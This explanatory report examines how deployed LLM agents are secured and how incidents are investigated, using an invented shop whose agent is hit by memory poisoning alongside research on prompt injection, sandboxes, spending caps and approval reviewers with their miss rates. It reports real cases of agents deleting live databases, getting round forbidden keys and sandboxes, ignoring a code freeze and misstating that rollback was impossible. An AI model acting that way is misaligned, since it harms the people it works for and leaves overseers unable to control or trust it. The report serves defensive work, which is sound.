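# Security controls for deployed LLM agents, and how incidents are investigated

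## How a deployed agent works and how it can cause harm

An LLM agent is a large language model that software runs in a loop, in which the model reads, decides what to do, calls tools and reads the results. Unlike a chatbot, which produces text for a person to use, an agent acts directly on other systems by sending email, editing records or moving money. Securing an agent therefore involves the old problem of controlling what a program may do on a company's machines. A newer problem is that the model chooses its actions based on text, much of which comes from strangers.

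The Australian Signals Directorate and five counterparts in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to grant them broad or unrestricted access (*Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, 2026).

Our example is an online shop with a support agent. The shop, its customers and all its figures are invented. The agent handles 2,000 tickets a day and makes about five tool calls per ticket, or 10,000 a day. It can read orders, send email, issue refunds and save notes to a memory that carries over from one ticket to the next.

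### One turn of the loop

A tool call is a structured request from the model that gives a tool name and arguments. The request has no effect until software executes it. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, written for developers who build on its Claude models, explains that the developer's code (or, for a few tools, Anthropic's servers) carries out the request and returns the result. The harness is the ordinary software around the model that builds the model's input, executes its tool calls and enforces rules.

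Suppose a customer of the shop writes that a $90 coffee grinder arrived broken. One turn then goes like this:

1. The harness builds the context, which is all the text the model gets at this step. It holds the shop's instructions, descriptions of the available tools, any saved notes that look relevant, and the ticket.
2. The model proposes a tool call, here a request to read the customer's order, with the order number as the argument.
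3. The harness parses the request and checks it against whatever rules the shop has set. It may run the call, alter it, block it or hold it until a person confirms.
4. The harness adds the result (date, price, payment method) to the context, and the loop starts again.

On the next turn the model might propose a $90 refund, and on the turn after that, an email to the customer. The loop ends when the model gives a final answer instead of another tool call.

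*Beyond Handcrafted Security* (2026) puts the same arrangement into notation. The agent consists of a model M with fixed parameters and a harness H made up of two functions. The first, φ, turns the history so far (τ) and the agent's stored memory and skills (ρ) into a context, c = φ(τ, ρ). The model then samples an output from the probabilities M assigns given c. The second function, ψ, turns that output into an operation or rejects it. A company that rents its model from a developer usually cannot change M, so most of the safeguards it can control are in φ or ψ.

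*Agents' Last Exam* (2026) documents a working harness with two features that matter for security. After each tool result, the harness checks whether the context has grown past a threshold and, if so, compacts the history before continuing. The exact wording that led to an early action may therefore be gone from the context later in the same task. The harness also places stored memory in the system prompt, the block of standing instructions that holds the operator's behavioural rules, so a note saved a week earlier reaches the model alongside those rules.

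### Why the model has no reliable boundary between instructions and data

Databases once had a similar-looking problem called SQL injection, in which an attacker types a fragment of database code into a web form and the database runs it. Programmers solved this with parameterised queries, which pass the user's input in a form that the database can never interpret as code. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that language models may never get an equivalent fix. A model receives the shop's policy and the customer's complaint as parts of one sequence of tokens (words and pieces of words), from which it predicts the next token.

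Developers wrap text in role tags that mark it as coming from the system, the user or a tool, and they train models to give some roles more authority than others. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested whether a model's internal activity reflects these tags. They placed identical web text in different tags and trained a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity, to recognise which tag surrounded it. They then gave the probe text whose style and tag disagreed. When text that sounded like a user's request carried a tool tag, the probe still classified it mostly as user text. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where the probe measured the least role confusion to 70% where it measured the most. This is a correlation, but in a more direct test, rewriting one kind of injected text in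 a neutral style, with its argument intact, cut its success rate from 61% to 10%.

So labels help but do not fully prevent attacks. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes delimiters, role labels and written warnings as useful practice that creates no hard security boundary. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) proves that perfect prevention is impossible in models that map instructions and data into one shared vector space with no enforced separation. The proof does not establish how rare a developer can make successful attacks, and it does not limit what a harness can refuse to execute.

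Even a perfect boundary between instructions and data would not prevent all harm. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) points out that false data can corrupt the arguments of a tool call even when the model follows no foreign instruction. For example, if an email gives the wrong account number, an agent that relies on it will pay the wrong person, even though the email contains no command.

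### Prompt injection and memory poisoning

Prompt injection is text that gets a model to follow an attacker's instructions. In direct injection, the attacker types the text into the channel meant for the agent's user. In indirect injection, the text is in material the agent reads while working, such as a web page, an email or a tool's output. In David C's example, a recruiter's system asks a model to score CVs, and one candidate has hidden a line in their CV telling the model to approve it. A hostile support ticket also counts as indirect injection here. The customer who writes it is in one sense the agent's user, but the agent works for the shop and reads tickets from a queue as material to deal with, which makes the ticket closer to the CV.

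Memory poisoning means planting false or hostile content in an agent's stored memory or knowledge base so that it takes effect in a later session. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel et al., 2026) describes an email that misstates where a user wants invoices forwarded. An agent without memory might leak one invoice, but an agent that stores the false preference may leak every invoice from then on, long after the email has left its context.

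To measure the effect, Yang and colleagues chained office, travel, banking and messaging tasks into 155 sequences. They appended one malicious instruction to one tool result and left the later tasks unaltered. They tested five open-source memory systems, each of which wrote to its store after every session and retrieved from it before the next. In the simplest setting, with untuned attack text, four of the systems stored some form of the instruction in at least 97% of runs. The fifth, Mem0, did so in 61%, possibly because it uses a model to extract facts and drops some of the other text.

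A stored instruction causes harm only if the system later retrieves it and the model acts on it. Agents carried out the attacker's aim on 8% to 21% of later tasks, depending on the memory system, and at least once in 15% to 46% of sequences. With the text tuned against each memory system, the ranges were 9% to 46% of tasks and 30% to 71% of sequences.

The share of later tasks affected by the attack fell to between 0% and 5% when the researchers first filled the memory with about 50 sessions of harmless conversation and mixed the kinds of task. It is unclear whether this rate or the earlier, higher one better fits a busy shop. The shop's memory would be full, but its tickets resemble one another far more than the mixed tasks did, which should make a planted refund rule easier to retrieve. At 2,000 tickets a day, a 1% rate would still affect 20 tickets daily.

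Commercial assistants have this weakness too. *Hidden in Memory* (2026) describes experiments in which outside content made ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini store fabricated memories about their users, which could influence the assistants' later behaviour when they became relevant. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) reports that storing and retrieving memories readily makes memory more useful over long tasks but also gives attackers more opportunities, and that existing injection defences only partly protect against these attacks.

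The invented shop suffers an attack of this kind. At 10:02 on day 1, its agent opens ticket T-481, which contains a false rule about where refunds go, and saves the rule to memory. The first loss comes about 28 hours later. From 14:10 to 17:10 on day 2, the agent issues 14 refunds of $90 each, $1,260 in all, to a single outside account. If the agent's calls are spread evenly over the day, it makes about 1,250 in those three hours, and about one in ninety is a fraudulent refund.

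### Four origins of harm

Someone at the shop who looks at the refunds at 17:10 cannot yet tell what caused them. It could have been an injected rule, a dishonest customer who talked the agent into issuing them, a model that confused two account numbers, or a thief who had stolen the key to the refund system. Each is an example of a different origin of harm and needs a different repair.

EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, is a well-known real example of injected instructions. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) describes how an email with hidden instructions could make the assistant reveal confidential data without the user doing anything. Researchers reported the flaw and Microsoft fixed it. The public advisories left out the logs and reasoning traces, so outsiders still cannot tell whether Copilot misidentified the hidden text as a user's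 request or identified it as hostile and followed it anyway.

A person can misuse an agent by asking openly, without any hidden text. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a hypothetical insider who tells a software-update agent to install a patch on all machines and also clean up the firewall logs. The insider isn't allowed to delete logs, but the agent has access to them and carries out both requests. Security engineers call this a confused deputy, meaning a program with high privileges that acts for someone with low ones. David C considers language models "inherently confusable" deputies, and says the possible damage is whatever an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools.

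An agent can also cause harm without an attacker. In August 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) commented on a news report about an AI assistant that made unapproved changes in a gym's booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the gym allowed. The assistant also removed another customer from a waiting list, which the user had not explicitly approved and the assistant could not reverse. Anthropic has found overeager behaviour and honest mistakes in internal tests of its own models. A typical mistake is mistaking a shared resource for a test copy. Anthropic lists misaligned models, which pursue goals of their own, as a separate threat. TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026) recounts cases from that summer in which models from several developers got out of test environments or into other companies' systems. In several of these cases, the model was using an unintended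 opening to pursue its assigned task.

The last origin is conventional security failures. Agents prove their identity to other services with secret keys or tokens, and anyone who steals one can act as the agent without involving the model. Ordinary bugs also belong here, and they can be hard to tell from misuse. When attackers took over Instagram accounts in spring 2026, Krebs on Security (2026) reported that instructions were circulating on Telegram for tricking Meta's AI support assistant into resetting passwords. Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general, attributes the takeovers to a bug in a separate code path and states that the tool itself worked as intended. According to Meta, that code path did not check whether the email address a person supplied belonged to the account, so the system sent reset links to strangers.

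The Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* report that 20,225 people were affected. According to The Decoder's *Instagram AI chatbot breach may have affected over to 20,000 accounts*, the attacks ran from about April 17 to May 31, and Meta considers the figure an upper bound because some resets may have been legitimate. Meta has an interest in clearing its AI product, but the two accounts are compatible, since people misused the assistant and a missing check let the misuse work. The fix belongs in the code, because even a better-trained model would have had no dependable check behind it.

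Most incidents will have more than one cause. Ezell and colleagues treat an incident as the end of a chain in which design choices and outside conditions both contribute to the agent's final error. In the shop, the chain includes both an injected rule and a refund tool that accepted an outside account.

### What a control can do

A control can prevent an action, limit its damage, detect it or record it, but few do all four. In the table, "main" marks a control's primary effect and "some" marks a weaker or occasional one.

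| Control | Prevents | Caps damage | Detects | Records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on tools and their arguments | main | main | some | |
| Approval before an action runs | main | | some | some |
| Least privilege (only the access the present task needs) | main | main | | |
| Training and filters against injection | some | | some | |
| Sandbox (an isolated environment with restricted files, programs and network) | some | main | | |
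| Monitoring and alerts | | some | main | |
| Logs | | | some | main |

Training and filters are rated only "some" for prevention because they work on the model's reading of text, where no firm boundary exists. David C therefore recommends that designers rely more on deterministic safeguards, meaning ordinary code that limits what the system can do whatever the model outputs. Such code also works the same way whether an attacker, a mistake or an overeager model produced the request, which Anthropic notes is true of blocking harmful actions in general.

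Detecting this kind of harm is harder than it appears from the table. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that when an attacker works through a trusted agent, the audit logs look legitimate and people discover the attack late. All 14 of the shop's bad refunds go through the proper tool under the agent's own identity, and $90 is an ordinary amount.

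## Limiting what the agent's tools can do

The shop's 14 bad refunds went through a tool that the shop had given its agent, and the tool accepted any destination account. A more restrictive design would have stopped or reduced the fraud, whatever text the model had read.

### Few tools, and narrow ones

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance for software developers, advises giving an agent few tools and few functions within each. According to Nakrani's summary, OWASP also advises against open-ended tools, such as one that runs any shell command or fetches any web address. The shop has most reason to question the tool that saves notes. Without it, the false refund rule in ticket T-481 would have disappeared from the agent's context when the ticket closed. But the agent would also forget useful things, such as which courier is running late this week.

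The agent needs to issue refunds, and the shop could allow this in two ways. It could give the agent a database shell that runs any query the model writes. A single line could then refund one order, refund 10,000 orders or delete the order table, and a program would have to interpret a whole query language to tell these apart. Or the shop could give the agent a function that only issues refunds and takes an order number and an amount, two values that a program can easily check.

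The shop's real function takes a third argument, the destination account, which is how the money got out. The simplest repair is to delete that argument and have the function look up the card that paid for the order. The model then has no field in which to put an outside account. On each call, the code would also check that:

- the order belongs to the customer who opened the ticket
- the amount, added to any earlier refunds, is no more than the customer paid
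- the amount is no more than $100

The cost is that a customer who has closed their card must wait for a member of staff.

A short tool list offers little protection if the agent can reach the same system another way. PocketOS, a start-up that makes software for car rental firms, lost its production database this way in April 2026. According to its founder, Jeremy Crane, whose account appears in Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*, a coding agent hit a credential problem during a routine task in a test environment. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume, which turned out to hold the live data.

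Railway, the company hosting the database, offers agents a predefined set of tools. *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's own account of the incident, reports that the agent instead found an access token on the user's machine and sent the delete command straight to Railway's general API. Abdelwahab writes there that an agent with the predefined tools cannot go rogue, but this is true only if the agent cannot reach such a token. For the same reason, the shop should put its refund checks in the refund system as well as in the harness, so that they apply to every caller.

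### Why a rule in code holds where a written rule may not

The shop could instead tell the model in the system prompt to refund only to the original card, but this would only make a bad refund call less likely. If the rule is in the harness's code, the harness compares the proposed destination with the card on file and rejects the call if they differ, whatever the context contains.

If a model had a 1 in 10,000 chance of breaking a written rule on each call, and the calls were independent, an agent making 10,000 calls a day would break the rule at least once on about 63% of days (1 − (1 − 0.0001)^10,000). An attacker who can reword a ticket and try again will get the model to break the rule more often.

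Improvado, a company that sells marketing-data software, reports that an agent broke a written rule during the company's own benchmark runs. The prompt prohibited the use of a certain API key, which billed for every call. Overnight, an agent got stuck, found the key in a local file and rewrote part of the test software to use it, which cost $1,768. Improvado then removed the key from the file, and daily spending on it fell by 99.4%. The company attributes the drop to the key's removal. It has a commercial interest in that explanation, but the explanation is plausible because the agents could no longer read the key from the file.

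The best-known failure of this kind happened in July 2025 on Replit, a platform where people build apps by describing them to an agent. Jason Lemkin, founder of the software-business community SaaStr, had declared a code freeze, meaning nothing was to change. SaaStr says he repeated the instruction many times, including eleven times in capitals. The agent kept making changes, then deleted a database with records of 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies. It also wrote that a rollback was impossible. Fortune (2025) reports that Lemkin recovered the data manually.

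The agent wrote afterwards that it had "panicked" on seeing empty query results. An explanation like this is generated text, so it is weak evidence of what caused the deletion. The deletion was possible because the app under development shared a database with its live version, which Lemkin's team had not realised. The agent could therefore write to live data throughout the freeze.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable. According to The Stack, he said Replit had begun automatically separating development and production databases. Replit also improved its rollback system, gave the agent access to the recovery documentation, and announced a planning mode in which users can talk to the agent without risking changes. SaaStr welcomed these measures but doubted that the planning mode would enforce a freeze.

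According to Replit's current documentation, the agent cannot modify the production database and, for most apps, can read it only through a read-only copy. The agent can still affect live data indirectly, because when a user publishes an app, Replit applies any changes in the structure of the development database to the production database. Replit flags changes that could remove data, lets the user test them on a copy and waits for approval. If a column has been renamed and the user overlooks Replit's question about it, the user can still lose the column's data.

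### Sandboxes and permitted destinations

Narrow functions suit a refund agent, but a coding agent needs at least one very general tool because its job is to run programs that nobody has written yet. The limits then have to be placed on the environment the tool runs in.

Anthropic added a sandbox to Claude Code, its coding agent, in October 2025. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* explains that the operating system lets commands change files only inside the current working directory. Network traffic can leave only through a proxy outside the sandbox, which checks each destination against a list of permitted domains and asks the user about new ones. The same limits apply to any script or program that a command starts, whereas checking only the command's text would miss what that script or program does.

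A sandbox needs to limit both network and file access. A hijacked agent with unrestricted network access could send out any secret file it can read. If only its network access were limited, it could alter files outside its directory, escape the sandbox and regain network access.

In Anthropic's internal use, sandboxing cut permission prompts by 84%, because commands run inside the sandbox no longer need a person's approval. This figure does not measure how much harm the sandbox prevents.

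Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes a February 2026 exercise in which a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that looked like routine setup work. One of its steps was to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address, which Claude did in 24 of 25 attempts. Because the instructions came from the user, defences that look for departures from the user's wishes could not detect the attack. Anthropic concludes that only limits on the environment would have worked, by blocking the outgoing request and keeping the credentials file out of reach.

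Data can leak through a destination that an agent is correctly permitted to contact. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, has to contact Anthropic's own servers, so its list of permitted destinations included their address. Outside researchers reported an attack in which a malicious file carried hidden instructions and a key to the attacker's Anthropic account. Following the instructions, Claude read the user's other files and uploaded them to the attacker's account through the permitted address. Anthropic fixed this by adding a proxy that passes only requests carrying the session's own token.

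Anthropic now thinks of each permitted domain as a "capability grant", because the agent gains every function available there. Likewise, if the shop permits only its email provider's address, the agent can still email customer records to anyone. A useful limit would restrict the recipients, for example to the customer who opened the ticket.

Sandboxes also fail because of software bugs. In three of the vulnerabilities that outsiders reported in Claude Code, the program acted on a project's files before the user had agreed to trust the folder. Across its products, Anthropic found that widely used isolation software worked but its own additions failed. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped a test sandbox through a previously unknown vulnerability. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) complains that makers of sandboxes rarely document them thoroughly, so buyers can't tell how far to trust them.

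Mikhalev (2026), in *Cypress Failures Are Untrusted Input to the AI Agent Triaging Them*, used a demonstration system to test how much limits on an agent's tools can do when the model falls for an attack nearly every time. The agent summarised failures from Cypress, a program that runs automatic tests on web apps. One failure message quoted a customer's delivery note, in which Mikhalev had planted instructions for the agent to leave the failure out of its summary, send the details to an outside address, call a shell tool and post a link containing the run's data.

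The agent could read the test run by only one route, could post only once, through a separate notifier, and held no credentials for the services around it. In tests between 8 and 29 November 2026, one of three open models tried to act on the note in 156 of 165 attempts to summarise a run, and the other two did so in 12 and 9. The limits stopped the models every time they tried to act on the note.

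This is good evidence that limits can hold even when the model fails. But it comes from one planted note in a small system that nobody uses in production, so it is only weak evidence that the limits would stop an attacker who has studied them and looks for a gap. The two more resistant models also copied the note into nearly every summary they wrote. A network rule can't prevent a misleading summary, and Mikhalev points out that a summary that hides a failed test could make a blocked software release look ready.

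### Caps and the largest possible loss

Argument checks apply to one call at a time, so an agent with a $100 limit per refund can still issue fourteen $90 refunds. Caps on the rate of calls and the total amount refunded limit the refunds' combined effect.

The shop caps each refund at $100 and allows its agent 20 refunds an hour. On day 2, three hours pass between the first bad refund and the moment someone notices. If the refunds stop then, the largest possible loss L depends on the cap per refund a, the hourly cap r and the time t:

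L = a × r × t = $100 × 20 per hour × 3 hours = $6,000

The shop actually lost $1,260, about a fifth of that. The bound assumes nothing about the attacker's skill or the model's quality. Each factor moves it in proportion:

| Cap per refund | Refunds per hour | Time until refunds stop | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 20 | 3 hours | $6,000 |
| $50 | 20 | 3 hours | $3,000 |
| $100 | 10 | 3 hours | $3,000 |
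| $100 | 20 | 1 hour | $2,000 |
| $100 | 20 | 24 hours | $48,000 |

The refund system has to count refunds across all the agent's sessions, because a cap of 20 per session would let ten parallel sessions issue 200. It also has to apply the cap to any 60-minute period. A counter that resets on the hour would reset three times between 14:10 and 17:10, allowing 80 refunds and a loss of $8,000. The maximum loss has to be calculated up to the time refunds stop, which may be well after the first alarm. This bound covers only refund money, not other harms such as a leaked customer list.

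Caps can also delay refunds to honest customers. Suppose one ticket in ten ends in a refund, which makes 200 a day, or a little over eight an hour. If refunds arrive at random at a steady rate, more than 20 will fall in the same hour only about once in nine months, so a cap of 20 an hour would rarely delay any. With a cap of 10, the shop would have to delay refunds in more than one hour in five. Real complaints bunch together, though, and refunds for a faulty batch of coffee grinders could exceed even the higher cap. If the shop lowered the cap per refund to $50, staff would have to handle every refund for a $90 grinder.

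Faster detection reduces the maximum loss without delaying legitimate refunds, though someone has to watch for alerts. InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* (2026) shows how slow detection can be. In May 2026, an operator gave an agent full access to an Amazon cloud account and told it to scan a hobbyist computer network. The agent rented five large servers and then repeatedly duplicated the whole setup. The operator noticed a day later, when Amazon charged their card $6,531.30. Amazon later reduced the bill to $1,894.

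InfoQ notes that Amazon's billing data can lag by 24 hours, while its log of calls records a new server within minutes. An alert on the call that creates a server would have cut detection time from a day to minutes. A rule against renting large servers would have lowered the cost of each call, even with nobody monitoring the account.

Cloud companies have started to offer faster caps. *Detect early and enforce firmly with Google Cloud's enhanced cost controls* (Nambi, 2026) announced a monthly cap that blocks further use of an AI service within minutes of reaching the limit. The block also stops everything else in the project that relies on the service, until someone lifts it by hand. Microsoft warns that if a monthly cap waits for spending to be tallied, it trips only after the run that overspent has finished. A monthly cap also lets a single night of overspending use up the whole month's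 allowance, which is a reason to follow Improvado in setting a separate cap for each task.

An agent can do damage faster than a person can respond to an alert. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* reports an allegation that Claude Code deleted 48,000 files in 103 seconds. A cap on deletions would have to act automatically to prevent this. Alternatively, the agent could work in a folder where it cannot delete anything. Claude Cowork has a setting that lets the agent read and write files but not delete them.

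### Reversible actions

The shop could also hold each refund as pending for 24 hours before any money moves. If it discovered the fraud after three hours, it could cancel all 14 refunds and lose nothing, but every honest customer would wait an extra day for their money. More generally, a hold of h hours reduces the bound to a × r × (t − h), or to zero when h is longer than t. Email drafts work similarly, since nothing leaves the shop until a person sends it.

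Soft deletion applies the same idea to data. The system marks something as deleted but keeps it for a set period. Railway's dashboard already gave users 48 hours to undo deleting a volume, but the API that the PocketOS agent used deleted volumes immediately. Railway has since extended the 48-hour period to that API. This gap is easy to overlook because engineers tend to build undo for the screen that people use, while agents often use the API behind it.

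Backups help if the agent cannot delete them too. Crane reported that Railway kept PocketOS's backups on the same volume as the data, so one command deleted both. Abdelwahab answers that Railway also keeps disaster backups at a separate site, and that the deletion made the customer's backups look unavailable in the dashboard. Railway recovered the data, which supports the claim that a copy survived. Computing reported that the recovery took two days. Meanwhile, PocketOS worked from a three-month-old backup, and its customers rebuilt bookings from payment records and emails. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* describes a worse loss, in which an agent with access to a production server erased months of work.

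Some actions cannot be undone. According to a UT Austin lecture, recovery tools "restore files, not privacy". If the shop's agent emails a customer's address to a stranger, a backup won't help, so the shop has to prevent such actions by limiting whom the agent can email or requiring approval before it sends.

### The evidence that limits leave

A limit can produce a record each time it blocks an action. A refund function can log the time, the ticket, the arguments and the rule that the call broke. A network proxy can log the blocked destination and the program that tried to reach it. A spending cap also leaves dated records, such as the emails that Google's cap sends at 50%, 80% and 100% of the budget.

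These records can reveal an attack that did no damage. If the shop had kept the destination argument but checked it against the original card, the refund system would have refused the first bad call at 14:10 and logged the outside account number. Legitimate refunds rarely go to someone else's account, so even one or two such refusals would justify an alert. An injected rule or a model mixing up two account numbers can produce the same refused call, so investigators need the ticket and the agent's context to determine the cause.

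Calls within the limits leave no such trace. The shop's bad refunds were $90 each and numbered fewer than five an hour, so they would not have reached either limit by themselves.

Isolation can also hide evidence of what an agent did. Claude Cowork runs code in a virtual machine, a simulated computer inside the real one, and a company's usual security software cannot monitor activity inside it. Administrators can export event logs afterwards, but Anthropic acknowledges that this is not the same as live monitoring.

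Undoing the damage can also destroy evidence. Replit's rollback restores files, the agent's memory and, if the user chooses, the database to an earlier state. In a case like the shop's, rolling back to before ticket T-481 would remove the false refund rule from memory, and investigators would lose their best evidence unless someone had copied it first.

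## Deciding which actions need approval

Code can block every refund to an outside account, but a customer who has closed their card needs the refund sent to one. A person or another system has to review that request when the agent makes it, and the shop must decide which of the agent's 10,000 tool calls a day to review this way.

### Sorting actions

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners want a person to approve actions "where the cost of error is high". Their examples, as quoted in Cybersecurity Dive, include resetting systems and deleting critical records. The harm from an error depends partly on whether the company can undo the action and on how many people, systems or later tasks it affects.

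Sorting actions by reversibility alone would not work for the shop. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Claude classified nearly a million tool calls from customers' software, and only 0.8% looked irreversible. But Anthropic's example of an irreversible action is an email to a customer, and the shop's agent may send 2,000 of those a day. A clumsy email that would require only an apology if sent to one customer could do serious damage if sent to the whole customer list.

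A reasonable sorting for the shop would be:

| Action | Can the shop undo it? | Cost of a mistake | Reach | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the order named in the ticket | Nothing to undo | Very low | One customer | Nobody; it runs freely |
| Refund up to $100 to the original card | With difficulty | Up to $100 | One customer | Second model |
| Email the customer who opened the ticket | No | Usually low | One customer | Second model |
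| Refund to any other account | No | Up to $100 each time | One order, but easy to repeat | Person |
| Save a note about refunds | Only before the agent uses it | Unknown | Every later ticket | Person |
| Email many customers | No | High | Many customers | Person |

The note from ticket T-481 led to 14 misdirected refunds the next day, and deleting it afterwards recovers none of them. Saving a note is the easiest of these actions to misjudge, because notes are so easy to save and delete that they look harmless.

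The harness should decide in code whether an action needs approval, based on the tool's name and arguments. The agent's own opinion of the risk is less useful because an attacker may have written part of its context. Staff can classify a handful of tools by hand, but a company with hundreds might want a model to do it. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) simulated a ban on one category of action and found that a model's labels failed to stop 14% of the tools that belonged in that category.

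### What an approver has to see

If the shop had asked an employee to approve the note from T-481 with only the prompt "Save note to memory?", the employee would probably have said yes. To decide sensibly, the employee would have needed the note's exact words, its source (a customer's ticket), the shop's real refund rule, and a warning that the note would affect later refunds.

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) reports that most approval prompts in production show only one raw command line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) points out that anyone who approves a routine-looking command to run a setup script authorises all the code inside it.

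Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested how much the prompt matters. In their main example, a user allows an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file and then asks to send that file to the auditor. The user has approved both the tool and the recipient, so the request looks fine to anyone who doesn't know what is in the file.

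Eighty volunteers, divided into four groups, each judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe. The first group saw only a short description of each request and approved 55% of the unsafe ones. The second group also saw the exact arguments and approved 43%. The third group saw the user's original restriction and a full log of earlier steps as well, and approved 32.5%. The fourth group got the same facts as the third, but arranged around a statement of the combined effect, with links to the steps that supported it, and approved 24%. The difference between the last two groups could be due to chance, so the study is better evidence for giving approvers the facts than for arranging them in a particular way.

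People took a median of 33 seconds to answer the fullest prompt, compared with 16 for the short description. They also approved fewer legitimate requests, 86% compared with 92%. At 33 seconds each, one person would need 92 hours to review a day of the shop's calls, but less than half an hour to review 50 of them.

The approval should also cover only the call that the person reviewed. Hossain and colleagues tie it to the exact arguments, so that an agent cannot get approval for a refund to one account and send it to another. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), based on interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of 115, recommends letting people reject a whole approach as well as a single action. Otherwise, an agent denied one outside account may propose another.

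### Approval fatigue

People who face many prompts tend to stop reading them. Users of Claude Code accept 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), compared with 93% in the earlier *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. A high acceptance rate doesn't prove carelessness, because most requests are harmless. If one request in 1,000 were harmful, a perfect reviewer would still accept 99.9% of them.

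In an experiment, Anthropic had a research vendor pay 1,053 professional testers to do coding work. In each session, the vendor replaced the command in one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous one. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers may have cared less than usual because the code wasn't their own, and Anthropic was promoting an automated alternative. Neither point easily explains why testers refused less often later in a session.

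People also approve actions they shouldn't even when they aren't tired. Yan asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions, such as reading the user's private messages, went beyond the assigned task. Participants who had to decide on every action approved 40% of those that went beyond the task, though they saw only 18 prompts. Many of these actions could seem helpful, and showing people fewer prompts would not change that.

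Some users turn off approval prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examines 290 reports of agents damaging files and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the agent's actions were approved automatically. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue, so software should not treat it as a lasting preference.

### Automated review

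Several companies now offer a second model that approves an agent's actions. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) examined five commercial agents and found that users often had to choose between frequent approval prompts and an automated reviewer that gave them little insight or control.

Claude Code's version is called auto mode. It has been the starting mode on every plan since version 2.1.283, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). File reads and searches run without a check, as do edits inside the project folder, which the user can review and reverse. Most other actions, including shell commands and web requests, go to a classifier, a second model that decides whether to block them. It first makes a quick decision that leans towards blocking. If the answer is to block, it considers the same material again and reasons before it decides.

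The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its tools. The agent therefore can't use its explanations to win approval, and text on a hostile web page can't reach the classifier directly. But the classifier may lack information it needs, such as who owns a job that the agent is about to cancel. A shop that copied this design would also have to exclude tickets from what it counts as the user's messages, or its classifier would treat an attacker's text as authorisation.

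When the classifier blocks an action, the agent gets the reason and can try a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, has a similar feature called auto-review. Actions the sandbox permits run without review, and a separate agent judges requests to go beyond it. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox, and the reviewer approved 713 of the other 720. After the seven refusals, Codex found a safer alternative four times and asked the user three times. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation, users still have to approve each app that Codex operates on their computer.

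The coding tool Cursor has a reviewer that can open files before deciding whether to block an action, so it can check what a script would do. Gomes and McPeak report in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that the reviewer blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews, but they do not publish a miss rate.

### Published error rates

A false alarm is a harmless action that the reviewer blocks, and a miss is a harmful one that it lets through. Anthropic and OpenAI have published these rates for their own products:

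| Reviewer | False alarms | Misses | Material used to measure misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code auto mode | 0.4% | 17% | 52 real actions that exceeded the user's request |
| Claude Code auto mode | | 5.7% | 1,000 synthetic data leaks |
| Claude Code auto mode, August 2026 | | 11% | The dangerous commands from the 1,053-tester experiment |
| Claude Code auto mode, August 2026 | | 7% | Synthetic attacks by Apollo Research, a safety company |
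| Codex auto-review | 0.9% | 9.7% | Synthetic cases of an overeager agent |
| Codex auto-review | | 0.7% | Synthetic prompt injections |

Anthropic measured the 0.4% on 10,000 real calls by its employees. The 17% is about nine of 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but treated weak evidence of consent as sufficient. For example, it took a request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) as permission to overwrite the project's history. The quick first stage missed only 6.6% but blocked 8.5% of harmless calls, so the second stage reduces interruptions but increases misses.

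OpenAI's 0.9% is the share of requests that auto-review refused although users had approved them. Since users approve nearly everything, some of these refusals may have been correct. The 0.7% miss rate covers three kinds of attack. It rises to 9.8% when destructive deletions and data tampering are included, with most misses in cases that OpenAI considers less serious.

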